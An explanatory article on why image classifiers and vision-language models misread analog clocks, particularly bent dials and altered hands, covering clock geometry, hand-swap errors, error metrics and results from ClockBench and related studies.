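# Why vision models fail on distorted clocks and other unusual renderings, and whether one error spreads to the rest

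## Naming a clock and reading a clock are different tasks

Computer vision systems name the objects in ordinary photographs well, but they do worse when an object's shape, parts, surface or surroundings look unusual. Clocks are convenient for studying this because each face shows a correct time to check answers against. In Salvador Dalí's painting *The Persistence of Memory* (1931), soft watches hang over a branch and the edge of a block. A person can still recognize a watch bent this way and can usually work out the time. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on ordinary and altered clocks. Its average error was about four minutes on ordinary clocks, 23 minutes on bent ones and just over an hour on clocks with thinner, arrow-tipped hands. Fu and colleagues assume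 that people could read all three kinds, but they report no test of human readers.

Newer models read clocks much better. ClockBench, a test by Alek Safar, covers 180 clock designs, of which people read about 90% correctly. The best model scored 13.3% when Safar launched the test in September 2025. The best score rose to 50.6% by March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and to 66.7% by September, according to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). That model still misread a third of the clocks, and explaining why requires separating two tasks that people perform almost at once. Naming means saying what kind of object an image shows, and reading means extracting the value that the object displays. Clocks at 3:00 and 9:00 have the same name but different readings.

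### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. It receives the image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, an older design that is still common, the first layer slides small grids of weights across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. Some weights produce a large sum wherever the picture has a vertical edge between dark and light, for instance. Each of the dozens of layers that follow does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. Later outputs therefore depend on larger areas of the picture and more elaborate patterns, such as a stretch of brushed metal, a curved rim or a ring of numerals.

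Near the end the network condenses its outputs into a single list of numbers, often by averaging over all positions in the picture. From that list it computes a score $s_k$ for every label $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The label with the highest probability is the answer.

The weights start out random. Developers run labelled photographs through the network, check how much probability it gave the correct label, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that raises that probability, repeating this over millions of examples. The standard version of ImageNet, a photograph collection used in much of the research on classifiers, has 1,000 labels, including "analog clock". Any pattern that predicts the label in the training photographs lowers the training error, whether it is the round outline, the numerals or the kitchen wall behind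 the clock. Because every clock has the same label whatever time it shows, training does not require the network to track where the hands point.

### From image patches to a text answer

A vision-language model, which Fu and colleagues call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text and answers in text. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4.1, but most of the openly documented models work in a similar way. A vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side. It converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for the patch's position, and passes the lists through layers that update each one with information from the others. A connecting layer then converts the results into the format that the language part uses for words. The language part processes them together with the question and generates an answer such as "10:10" one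 piece of text at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one and adds it to the answer.

No step in this procedure has to measure an angle. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a minute hand 80 pixels long crosses about five patches, each 16 pixels wide. One minute of time moves the hand's tip about eight pixels, or half a patch. To read the time, the encoder has to preserve that small shift and the language part has to use it. Current systems accept larger pictures, which helps. But developers often train the encoder to match photographs with their captions, and a caption such as "old station clock" fits any position of the hands.

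Whether a network can read a clock also depends on its training, though. ItsAboutTime, a clock reader from 2022, has a standard convolutional network, a type that usually classifies images, but it can tell the time because its developers trained it on times. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) use it alongside two large vision-language models to check the clocks that their image generator draws.

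### The steps of reading a clock

Reading an ordinary two-handed clock takes five steps:

1. Find the dial, including its centre and the 12.
2. Find the hands, and keep them apart from numerals, logos and any second hand.
3. Decide which is the hour hand and which the minute hand, usually by length and thickness.
4. Estimate the direction of each hand.
5. Convert the two directions to a time.

*Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) divides the task more coarsely, into detecting the positions of the hands and converting them to a time. Stanford HAI adds that an error in one step may cause errors in the next. The finer division is useful because a model can get the directions of both hands right and still give a time that is hours off.

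The geometry is simple. Measure angles clockwise from the 12. The minute hand covers 360° in an hour, or 6° a minute. The hour hand covers 30° an hour, so it creeps forward by half a degree every minute. At $h$ hours and $m$ minutes, counting 12 as 0, the hands stand at

$$\theta_{\text{hour}} = 30h + \frac{m}{2}, \qquad \theta_{\text{minute}} = 6m$$

degrees. Güzelant and colleagues use the same formulas in radians.

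At 2:35 the hour hand is at 60 + 17.5 = 77.5° and the minute hand is at 210°. In *It's Always 10:10*, a study of whether image generators can draw a requested time, Cazzaniga (2026) describes the same hour hand as seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3, and the minute hand as exactly on the 7. Reading the clock means running the formulas backwards. Dividing 210 by 6 gives 35 minutes. Dividing 77.5 by 30 gives 2.58, and dropping the fraction leaves the hour, 2.

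In a hand swap, a reader takes the hour hand for the minute hand and the reverse. The hand at 210° then becomes an hour hand on the 7, the hand at 77.5° becomes a minute hand just short of 13 minutes, and the time appears to be 7:13. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (Fuego, 2026), a blog post that its author wrote together with an AI model, describes this case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 2:35 as 7:15. The trials were informal, but the answer is so close to the swapped time that it is hard to think of another explanation. At a true 7:13 the hour hand would be 6.5° past the 7, but here the supposed hour hand points straight at it. A reader needs a fairly precise estimate of the hand's direction to notice the mistake.

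### Four kinds of distorted rendering

A distorted rendering alters an object's geometry, parts, surface or setting but leaves the object recognisable to people. Each kind of change makes a different part of clock reading harder.

The hands of a bent or tilted clock can appear at different angles in the picture than on the dial. If a wall clock is turned sideways until it looks half as wide as it is high, a hand pointing to the 2, at 60° on the dial, appears at about 41° in the picture. The formulas apply only to angles on the dial, so a reader has to undo the tilt or go by the numerals, which have shifted along with the hand. Hand-drawn clocks cause the same problem when the numerals are out of place. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on scanned cognitive assessments, shows a drawn clock at 8:20 that the model read as 10:30, placing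 both hands two numerals too far clockwise. A model could make that error by assuming the layout of a normal dial and ignoring the numerals on the paper, but a single drawing cannot establish that this one did.

A clock with altered parts keeps the usual dial shape but has unusual hands or numerals. Examples include the arrow-tipped hands of Fu and colleagues and hands of nearly equal length. The paper on scanned assessments has a drawing with nearly equal hands that shows 12:20. The model read it as 4:00, swapping the hour and minute hands. The paper reasonably classes the drawing as ambiguous, since it is clearly a clock but a person might also hesitate over the time. Some distorted clocks are easy to name but hard for everybody to read, so a model's errors on them mean little without human scores on the same images.

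Changing a clock's surface or style doesn't change any of its angles. For example, someone might make the dial black, or redo a plain computer drawing as a photograph of a brass clock. Güzelant and colleagues made over 10,000 training images this way, in 12 visual styles, keeping the hands of each source clock in place. The dial state, which is the value a dial shows regardless of the image's viewpoint, lighting or style, stays the same.

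An altered setting changes only what surrounds the clock, as when a station clock lies in a meadow. Dalí's painting bends the watches, renders them in oil paint and places them on an empty shore, so a model's error on it could come from any of these changes. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by making one set of images with bent dials and a separate set with altered hands.

### What an unfamiliar image can test

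Developers usually test a model on new images from the same kind of source as its training images. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that has learned how clocks work from one that has learned which time tends to go with which sort of picture, because both will score well.

This is a practical worry with photographs of clocks, because watch advertising has shown hands at 10:10 for decades. When Cazzaniga asked 52 image generators for three clocks and specified no time, 67% of the images had all three at 10:10. Those systems only draw clocks, but models that read them can show a similar habit. Saxena and colleagues print answers for six sample clocks, none of which shows 10:10. Qwen2-VL, a small open model, answered 10:10 for five of them. The same habit would have made it look competent on a page from a watch catalogue, where the hands are usually set to 10:10.

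Vision models may do better with familiar times as well as familiar-looking clocks. When Güzelant and colleagues requested quarter-hour times from their generator, ItsAboutTime, a specialised clock reader, read both hands as within 6° of the target on 77.7% of the resulting clocks, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.6 and 63.1% for Claude Opus 5. When they requested 48 other times, ItsAboutTime's figure was 77.6%, but GPT-5.6's fell to 50.7% and Claude Opus 5's to 46.7%. Worse drawings should have lowered ItsAboutTime's figure too, so the two general models probably read these times less accurately. Rounding to a familiar time would produce this drop, since it would cause errors at the other times but not at quarter hours.

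Fu and colleagues conclude from GPT-4.1's failure on distorted clocks that it had memorised patterns from its training images. They may be right, but the failure alone does not prove it. A poor score on an unfamiliar image shows that what the model learned does not extend to that image, but it does not show which step went wrong. The encoder might lose a thin hand, for example, even if the model's later steps work correctly.

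### Accuracy and mean absolute error

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, either exactly or within a stated tolerance. Saxena and colleagues require an exact match. Güzelant and colleagues apply a 6° tolerance to each hand separately, which allows an error of one minute on the minute hand but twelve minutes on the hour hand. All wrong answers count the same, so a reading that is five minutes out lowers accuracy as much as one that is five hours out.

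Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. A clock face is a circle, and a reading of 12:05 for 11:55 is wrong by ten minutes, not by nearly twelve hours. Saxena and colleagues therefore take the shorter way round. With true times $t_i$ and answers $\hat t_i$ in seconds, and 43,200 seconds in twelve hours,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\left(|t_i-\hat t_i|,\; 43200-|t_i-\hat t_i|\right).$$

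The largest possible error is six hours, so a model that always gives the same answer will be wrong by three hours (10,800 seconds) on average if the true times are evenly spread. Three of the seven models that Saxena and colleagues tested in early 2025 did about as well as that, with mean errors between 10,800 and 11,200 seconds.

Hand swaps weigh heavily in this average. Reading 2:35 as 7:13 is an error of 278 minutes. A model that reads 99 clocks perfectly and makes that one swap on the hundredth has an accuracy of 99% and a mean error of 2.8 minutes. A model that is two minutes off on every clock has a smaller mean error, even though its exact-match accuracy is zero. Ten such swaps in a hundred raise the average to 28 minutes, even if the other readings are perfect. The size of the error also depends on the time shown. At 2:11 the hands almost coincide, so swapping them changes the reading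 by only a few seconds.

A mean error of an hour, like GPT-4.1's on arrow-tipped hands, can come from misjudging every hand's direction slightly or from swapping the hands on a minority of clocks. Only the individual answers can show which. The median, the middle error when all are sorted by size, is less sensitive to a few extreme cases. On ClockBench, Stanford HAI gives median errors of roughly one to three hours for models when they get the time wrong, against three minutes for people. A few unusual clocks can't explain medians that large. Recording each hand separately also helps. Cazzaniga asked AI readers where the shorter and longer hands pointed and never used their stated time, so swaps could be counted separately.

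### Which experiments test which task

Most of the research on surface texture, outline and background tested naming. Experimenters altered photographs and checked whether an image classifier still chose the right label. The research on bent dials and unusual hands tested reading, by having vision-language models tell the time. Results from classifiers can suggest where a vision encoder might be weak, and the two kinds of system often share training methods. But a classifier's failure to label a clock with an odd surface doesn't show that it would misjudge the angle of a hand, because it only had to choose a label.

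Saxena and colleagues asked models what time was shown "on the clock in the given image" and told them to output only the time. Because the question had already named the object, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model recognised the clock or would have called it a plate.

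## What happened when clocks were distorted

Fu and colleagues drew their test clocks by computer, so they knew the exact time each one showed and could change the dial and hands separately. They made three versions: an ordinary clock, a clock with a bent dial, and a clock with a normal dial but thinner hands that ended in arrowheads. For each version, they had GPT-4.1 read clocks set to 150 randomly chosen times.

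| Version of the clock | Mean absolute error | Compared with ordinary clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 232 seconds (4 minutes) | – |
| Bent dial | 1,381 seconds (23 minutes) | 6 times as large |
| Thinner hands with arrowheads | 3,727 seconds (62 minutes) | 16 times as large |

GPT-4.1 was usually close on ordinary clocks, but when the hands looked different, its answers were too inaccurate to be useful for telling the time. It still did better on the altered clocks than if it had given the same answer for every one, which would be wrong by three hours on average.

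Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, although with only 150 clocks per version, a few very bad readings can move an average a good deal. No reading can be wrong by more than six hours, which limits how widely the errors can scatter around a given average. Even with the widest possible scatter, the 39-minute gap between bent dials and arrow-tipped hands is about three times its standard error (the typical variation caused by choosing times at random), and the gap between ordinary and bent clocks is about two and a half times its standard error.

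### Altered hands did more harm than a bent dial

Surprisingly, GPT-4.1 had more trouble with thinner, arrowheaded hands than with bent dials. A reader has to correct for a bent dial, whereas the altered hands still point in the same directions as ordinary ones. If GPT-4.1 had been finding the hands reliably and measuring their angles, the bent dials should have been harder.

GPT-4.1's average error of 62 minutes means that it got the hour wrong on at least some of the clocks, and probably on many, because a reading with the correct hour is always off by less than an hour. One possible cause is mistaking the hour and minute hands for each other. At a random time, this swap produces an average error of just under three hours, so swaps on about a third of the clocks would account for the whole 62 minutes.

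The vision encoder may also have missed some of the thin hands. Fu and colleagues changed the hands' thickness and tips together, so their averages cannot show which change hurt performance.

*Lost in Time*, an earlier study by Saxena and colleagues, suggests that arrowheads alone can cause errors. The researchers included a group of clocks with arrows for hands because they expected arrows to be more obvious pointers, but stylised hands increased the errors. This is weak evidence, since the whole test had 62 clocks in six groups and the models did badly on ordinary dials too. The best of the seven models, Gemini 2.0, gave exactly the right time on 14 clocks. One group had clocks set exactly on the hour, which should be the easiest times to read. Six of the seven models read 12:00 correctly, but none of them did so for 2:00, 4:00 or 5:00.

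Fu and colleagues' test does not show that hands matter more than dials in general, because a bend and a change of hands can't be compared on a common scale. A gentle bend might move the hands by only a few degrees, and a stronger one might have produced larger errors than the arrowheads did. The test also has no scores from people, so the thin hands may have been harder for anyone to read.

Fu and colleagues attribute these failures to memorised patterns and suspect that the training images include too few clocks set to different times. Memorisation would explain why the model did well on ordinary clocks and badly on both altered kinds. It explains why the model did better on bent dials than on arrow-tipped hands only if bent dials are closer to the training images. That is plausible, because any clock photographed from the side has a squashed dial, but nobody outside OpenAI can check which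 images GPT-4.1 was trained on.

### More models in the journal version

The figures above come from a single model. Fu and colleagues also published their work in the July/August 2025 issue of *IEEE Internet Computing*, and that version seems to cover more models. According to the 3L3C blog post *Why AI Still Struggles to Read an Analog Clock*, the researchers tested four models on clocks from a synthetic collection showing more than 43,000 different times. Twelve hours contain 43,200 seconds, so the collection probably has a clock for every second.

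3L3C reports that all four models initially failed to read the clocks accurately. This does not necessarily contradict GPT-4.1's average error of four minutes on ordinary clocks, since a model can have a small average error and still read few clocks exactly. The post adds that performance often collapsed on clocks with warped faces, unusual hands or both. It does not give separate errors for each model, so we can't tell whether unusual hands hurt performance more than warped faces did in all four.

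Stanford HAI similarly reports that the models in the journal study improved on familiar clock styles after further training on 5,000 synthetic clocks, but still had trouble with distorted dials, thinner hands and photographs of real clocks. Models other than GPT-4.1 evidently had the same weakness.

### A wider range of unusual clocks

ClockBench covers many more kinds of clock face and includes human scores. In the first round, Alek Safar compared 11 models from six companies with five human readers, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. He drew 36 clock faces from scratch and showed each at five different times, for a total of 180 clocks. The designs vary in their numerals, hour markers, orientation and background, and some run backwards. Safar keeps most of the images private so that developers cannot train on them.

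Some of the clocks show impossible times, because the positions of the hands contradict each other. For example, when the hour hand is exactly on the 3, the minute hand has to be on the 12. A reader therefore has to decide first whether the time is possible. Safar counted 37 impossible clocks among the 180, while Grok 4, a model from xAI, called 114 (63.3%) impossible. It read only 0.7% correctly.

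Roman numerals were the hardest feature, with the models averaging 3.2% accuracy, followed by numerals set in a circle at 4.5%. The models also struggled with second hands, colourful backgrounds and mirrored dials, and did better on plain dials with Arabic numerals. They did best, at 23.6%, on clocks with only an hour hand, but Safar allowed a larger margin of error on those clocks, so the figure does not show that the models saw a single hand more clearly.

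A mirrored dial is hard to read because its numerals run anticlockwise. At 2:35, the hands of a mirrored clock are in the same position as the hands of an ordinary clock at 9:25. A model that ignores the numerals will get the wrong time even if it measures the angles accurately.

The effect of Roman numerals is harder to explain, because using them doesn't change the position of anything on the dial, and people can read many clocks that have no numerals at all. The models may have been finding the hour by looking for the numeral nearest the hand, in which case an unfamiliar numeral would cause errors. Clocks with Roman numerals may also tend to have ornate hands or other features that are hard to read. Each ClockBench design combines several features, so the average for one feature includes the effects of the others. Fu and colleagues changed the dial and the hands separately, which is a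 better way to find causes. But Saxena and colleagues also found more errors on clocks with Roman numerals, so the difficulty does not depend on Safar's drawings.

### Models could calculate with times they had read

Safar also asked the models follow-up questions that required them to add or subtract an amount of time, turn one of the hands by a given angle, or convert the time to another time zone. The Decoder reports that when a model had read a clock correctly, it almost always got these right too.

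The question about turning a hand is the most informative of the three. Working out what time a clock will show after its minute hand turns 90° clockwise requires converting 90° to 15 minutes, and the same rule converts a hand's direction into a time. The models could evidently use this rule when given a starting time. Their errors came from misreading the hands' positions or confusing which hand was which, or from failing to apply the rule to what they read from the image.

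This evidence covers only the clocks that the models read correctly, which were few in the first round. The clocks they misread might have caused other problems too. However, the results of *Lost in Time* suggest the same conclusion. OpenAI's o1 answered 80% of the calendar questions correctly, including some that required counting to the 153rd day of the year, but gave the exact time on fewer than 5% of the clocks.

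### Scores rose quickly within a year

The best score on ClockBench has risen about fivefold since Safar launched it.

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 13.3% |
| January 2026 | Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct (Alibaba) | 39.4% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 High (OpenAI) | 50.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max (OpenAI) | 66.7% |

The January figure comes from Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*, and the last two come from Stanford HAI and Illingworth. The human score was 89.1% at launch and is now 90.7%. OpenAI and its competitors have released stronger models since September, so the best score is now probably higher than 66.7%.

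The first figure in the table is not quite comparable with the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% at launch but 18.9% on a later leaderboard on the project's own page, ClockBench's *Clock Bench*. GPT-5 went from 8.4% to 11.1% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 5.6% to 8.3%. Safar seems to have first scored only the 143 of 180 clocks that showed a possible time, and later included the impossible ones, for which the right answer is that the clock shows no valid time. This would explain the higher scores. The launch scores all correspond to whole numbers of clocks out of 143, and the later scores to whole numbers out of 180.

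On that assumption, the fair starting point for the trend is 18.9%, and the best score has still risen quickly, by a factor of about three and a half in a year. The new way of counting also makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that called every clock impossible would be right on 37 of 180, or 20.6%, without reading any of them, which is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18.9%.

GPT-5.6 Sol Max clearly does not have this problem. Its score corresponds to 120 correct answers out of 180. At most 37 of those can be for impossible clocks, so it must have read at least 83 of the other 143 clocks correctly. People get about 163 of the 180 right.

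The rise in scores does not show whether the newer models have learned a general method. IPTC (2026), the research centre in Madrid that took part in Fu and colleagues' study, concludes that larger models and more training data do not necessarily bring deeper understanding. Illingworth argues that the gap closed once somebody had turned clock reading into a benchmark, because a clock has a right answer and anyone can produce as many labelled examples as they like. Both could be right. Safar's images are private, so developers can't easily train on the test itself, but they can generate thousands of clocks with Roman numerals and mirrored dials. A model trained that way would do better on ClockBench but might still fail on a kind of clock that was missing from its training data.

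OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11.1% at its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 scored 15%, and GPT-5.4 scored 50.6%. The jump between the last two could have come from training aimed at clocks or dials, a better vision encoder, or larger input images, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

ClockBench gives one overall score for a mixture of designs, so its results don't show whether thin, arrow-tipped hands are still harder for models than a bent dial. A newer model could have gained most of its points on numerals and backgrounds and still be weak on unusual hands.

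Recent models are probably much more reliable on ordinary clocks than their ClockBench scores suggest. Cazzaniga had two AI readers examine 1,799 images of generated clocks without telling them what time the image generator had been asked to show. They agreed on 96 to 97% of the dials. Both could still have been wrong on some of these, and many of the clocks showed 10:10, which a model might answer by default. But two readers that often misread the hands would be unlikely to agree so consistently.

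### Models of the same date differ widely

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 led ClockBench with 50.6%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 32.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 8.9%. Gemini and Claude were much closer on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that involve diagrams, charts and tables, where Stanford HAI reports 88.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 had 86.7% on MMMU but only 15% on ClockBench. How well a model answers general questions about pictures is therefore a poor predictor of whether it can read a clock.

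Even two versions of the same model can score very differently. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 235B has an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Thinking" version, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning. On the ClockBench leaderboard, the Instruct version scores 39.4% and the Thinking version 14.4%. Similarly, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 32.8%, while the version set to reason at length scores 11.1%.

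GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 took first place at high reasoning settings, so long reasoning does not rule out a good score. It could still make clock reading worse in some cases, because a model that writes several paragraphs about a picture could abandon a correct first impression, for instance by deciding that the hands contradict each other. But the two Qwen versions also went through different training after they split, which could account for the gap between them. A poor score does not have to mean that the vision encoder is too weak to detect the hands. Two versions of a model usually have encoders of the same design, and one of the Qwen versions read far more clocks than the other.

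Differences this large limit what we can conclude from testing one model. GPT-4.1 had a 62-minute error on arrow-tipped hands, but another model from the same month might have done much better or worse. The kinds of mistake may be more consistent across models than the scores. Fuego ran several thousand informal trials, mostly on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, and found that their performance varied considerably while the basic types of error stayed the same.

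### None of the tests asked what the object was

Fu and colleagues, Saxena and colleagues, and Safar all asked models to report a time, but none asked them to name the object. Safar came closest by asking whether a clock shows a valid time. But that question is about the positions of the hands, and a model must already treat the picture as a clock to answer it.

Later researchers have worded their questions similarly. Güzelant and colleagues' prompt to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 begins "Look at this analog clock image carefully." The developers tested *Time Wizard*, a small clock-reading model from 2026, and several large models on 200 photographs they had already cropped to the clock. The models did not have to find the clock in a room or tell it from a plate on the wall.

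This wording suits a test of reading because it keeps failures to recognise the object from lowering the score. A correct time on an unusual clock is still some evidence that the model recognised it, since a model can hardly read a clock without finding the dial and hands. GPT-4.1's answers on arrow-tipped clocks were much closer to the correct times than guesses would have been, so it must have read the hands at least partly on many of those clocks.

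## Telling the hour hand from the minute hand

Three cues distinguish the hour hand from the minute hand. The hour hand is shorter, it is usually thicker, and its position between the numbers has to match the minutes, so at half past two it stands midway between the 2 and the 3. A reader who uses all three cues can still tell the hands apart when one is missing, but a model that relies on a single cue may swap them if a designer changes that cue.

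### GPT-4.1 swapped the hands on 45 clocks

Fu and colleagues sorted GPT-4.1's readings of the clocks with thin, arrow-tipped hands by whether the model had confused the hour and minute hands. They left out six readings because they could not clearly tell what had gone wrong.

| Reading | Number of clocks | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Hands swapped | 45 | 10,089 seconds (2 hours 48 minutes) |
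| Hands not swapped | 99 | 882 seconds (15 minutes) |
| Excluded | 6 | – |

Multiplying each average by its number of clocks gives about 454,000 seconds of error for the swapped readings and 87,000 for the others. The swapped readings therefore account for 84% of the total error on the 144 sorted clocks, although they are only 31% of the readings. Counting the six excluded clocks lowers the swapped readings' share of the error to about 81%.

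GPT-4.1's errors are about as large as swapping the hands would produce. A reader who swaps the hands misjudges each one's direction by roughly the angle between them, which averages 90° at random times. On the 45 swapped clocks, GPT-4.1's average error was 84° for the hour hand and 81° for the minute hand.

These swaps explain why altered hands caused larger errors than bent dials. Without them, the average error on altered hands would have been 882 seconds, less than the 1,381 seconds on bent dials. The bent-dial figure includes some swaps, but Fu and colleagues found that they were less frequent there and that misjudged directions caused most of the errors. GPT-4.1 never swapped the hands on the 150 ordinary clocks.

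Swaps were not the only problem, however. An error of 882 seconds is still almost four times the average on ordinary clocks.

### Thickness is the suspected cue

Fu and colleagues infer that GPT-4.1 relied too heavily on thickness to tell the hands apart, probably because its training images were not varied enough. This inference is reasonable, because the altered hands still differed in length and a model that used length should have had little trouble.

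The arrowheads may have contributed too, since an arrowhead widens the tip of a hand and could make its length harder to judge.

GPT-4.1 must also have used some other information. If it had chosen between the hands at random, it would have swapped them on about 72 of the 144 clocks, and a total as low as 45 would be very unlikely. It may have partly used length, or the thinner hands may still have differed slightly in thickness.

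Fuego saw a similar effect in informal trials with Claude Opus 4.7. The model read 3:00 correctly when the hour hand was short and thick. When Fuego drew both hands long and thin, with only a modest difference in length, it answered 12:15 in all five trials, which is the time a reader gets by swapping the hands. Both length and thickness had become weaker cues, so the result doesn't show which one Opus had been using.

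The wording of a prompt may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also read 3:00 as 12:15 after Fuego turned on its reasoning mode, told it to check its work and warned it that it tended to read the hour hand as too far forward. Fuego says the warning made the model overcorrect, but swapping the hour and minute hands would give the same answer.

### The position of the hands can reveal a swap

Gears connect the two hands of a clock, so most combinations of hand positions never occur. Readers can use this to check whether they have mistaken one hand for the other, even if the hands look identical.

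For example, a reader who mixes up the hands at 2:35 will read the time as 7:13, but the hand taken for the hour hand is 6.5° short of where it should be at 7:13. Only a reader who judges directions more precisely than that will reliably notice the mismatch.

The mismatch varies with the time. It never exceeds 15°, because beyond that the hand would fit a neighbouring hour better, and over twelve hours it is spread evenly between 0° and 15°. We can use this to estimate how often the check would help GPT-4.1. In a swapped reading, the supposed hour hand is really the minute hand. GPT-4.1 misjudged the minute hand's direction by an average of 1.6° on ordinary clocks and 5.8° on the altered clocks where it did not swap the hands. The mismatch is smaller than 1.6° at about a tenth of all times, and smaller than 5.8° at about two fifths.

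Thin hands may therefore have lowered accuracy both by removing thickness as a cue and by making the resulting mistakes harder to notice. This is only a rough estimate, and nobody has shown that GPT-4.1 checks the hands' positions against each other.

### Swapped hands show another valid time at 132 moments

At some moments the mismatch is zero. The physicist Andrei Sakharov reportedly came up with a puzzle about these moments in 1985, while on hunger strike. According to ProofWiki's *Ambiguous Times/Historical Note*, the dim light in his hospital room sometimes made it hard to tell the wall clock's hour hand from its minute hand. He imagined a clock with hands of equal length and asked when it would be impossible to know which of two times it showed.

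A short way to find these moments is to imagine a third hand. Let $u$ be the position of the hour hand as a fraction of a full circle, starting from 0 at the 12. The minute hand turns twelve times as fast, so it stands at $12u$, ignoring whole turns. Now treat the minute hand as if it were an hour hand. Its own minute hand would turn twelve times as fast again and stand at $144u$. Swapping the real hands gives a valid time whenever this imaginary hand lines up with the real hour hand, which means that $144u$ and $u$ differ by a whole number of turns:

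$$144u - u = 143u = n, \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, 142.$$

This gives 143 moments in twelve hours. At 11 of them, $12u - u = 11u$ is a whole number, so the hands point in the same direction and swapping them changes nothing. The remaining 143 − 11 = 132 moments are ambiguous. They form 66 pairs, since each moment has a partner that looks the same with the hands exchanged.

*Clock confusion solution* (2010), from the University of Cambridge mathematics magazine *Plus*, reaches the same total by comparing angles, and a reader's comment below it gives the argument with the third hand. One ambiguous pair of times is 2:26:01 and 5:12:10. A second hand would distinguish them, because it would be just past the 12 at 2:26:01 and on the 2 at 5:12:10.

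Ambiguous moments come about every five minutes, but none falls on an exact minute, so a perfect reader could always detect a swap on a clock set to a whole minute. In practice the difference can be far too small to see. For instance, 12:20 is only eight seconds before an ambiguous moment whose partner is 4:01:41, so swapping the hands at 12:20 leaves them less than 1° from a valid position.

The model in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* read a drawing of 12:20 as 4:00. People don't draw clocks to within a degree, so the position of the hands could not have helped it tell which was the hour hand. The paper attributes 62.3% of the errors in its clock-drawing task to ambiguous drawings like this one and considers the model's answers to them reasonable.

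### Forgiving swaps rescues few answers on photographs

In *It's Time to Get It Right*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models swap the hour and minute hands in photographs of real clocks. Their dataset, TickTockVQA, has 12,483 images of clocks, including wall clocks, tower clocks and wristwatches. At least two of the researchers labelled each image with the time shown. The 5,247 test images came from two public photograph collections and from films.

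They scored each model twice. Under the strict score, the hour has to be right and the minutes have to be within two of the true value. The other score also accepts the time that results from swapping the hands. At 3:30, for example, the hour hand is at 105° and the minute hand at 180°, so 6:18 counts as correct too. These are the results for three fairly small open models before any training on the photographs:

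| Model | Strict score | Swaps forgiven |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.04% | 7.26% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.12% | 3.05% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 1.41% | 2.02% |

Counting answers that swapped the two hands as correct raised accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The prompt explained that the hour hand is "the short, thick one", so the task did not require prior knowledge of the convention, but the models still had to identify each hand in the image.

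The gains look larger when hours and minutes are scored separately. Llama's accuracy on minutes rose from 8.58% to 16.85%, almost exactly what random guessing would produce, though Choi and colleagues take the rise as further confirmation that it confused the hands. A tolerance of two minutes either way covers five of the sixty possible answers, so a guess is right 8.3% of the time, and accepting a second answer nearly doubles the chance. Luck can also explain Llama's 0.6-point gain on the full time, since a random guess has about a 0.7% chance of matching any particular time within the tolerance. Qwen gained 1.2 points, which could include some real swaps, but not many.

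### Why swaps dominate one test and hardly matter in the other

Forgiving a swap lowers the measured error only if the model has judged the directions of both hands well, which GPT-4.1 could usually do on clean computer drawings. Apart from the swaps, it was about 15 minutes off on average, even with altered hands. The swaps added several hours of error on 45 clocks, which made up most of the total.

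Qwen was much worse at reading the photographs. It gave the minutes to within two on only 22% of them and the correct hour on 18%. Most of its answers were wrong whichever hand it took for the hour hand.

The two studies also use different measures: one averages the size of the errors and the other counts correct answers. This is not the main reason they disagree, because Choi and colleagues also calculated average errors, and forgiving swapped hands on these photographs lowered Qwen's average error only from 148.6 to 146.8 minutes.

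A model can therefore often swap the hands without the forgiving score showing it. Choi and colleagues treat the gap between the two scores as a direct measure of confusion between the hands, but the gap also depends on how well the model judges directions. When they trained Llama on the photographs, its strict score rose to 45.78% and its forgiving score to 48.10%. The gap grew from 0.6 to 2.3 points, even though the share of swapped answers among those that fitted the hands one way or the other fell from 30% to 5%. The gap widened because training gave Llama many more readings that were accurate apart from the swap. The 30% is uncertain because some of the matches before training were probably lucky guesses.

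A better measure would be how often a model swaps the hands when it has read their directions accurately. By that standard, GPT-4.1's swaps on 31% of the altered clocks are a serious weakness, and they would be hard to see in a test where the model could barely find the hands.

### Attaching the right length to the right direction

Hand swaps resemble the binding problem, cognitive scientists' term for the more general difficulty of attaching each property to the right object. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, give the example of telling a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Both pictures contain the same colours and shapes, so a list of properties isn't enough to tell them apart. Similarly, a model could register that a clock has a short hand, a long hand, a line at 77.5° and a line at 210°. Unless it also connects each length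 to a direction, it can't tell whether the time is 2:35 or about 7:13.

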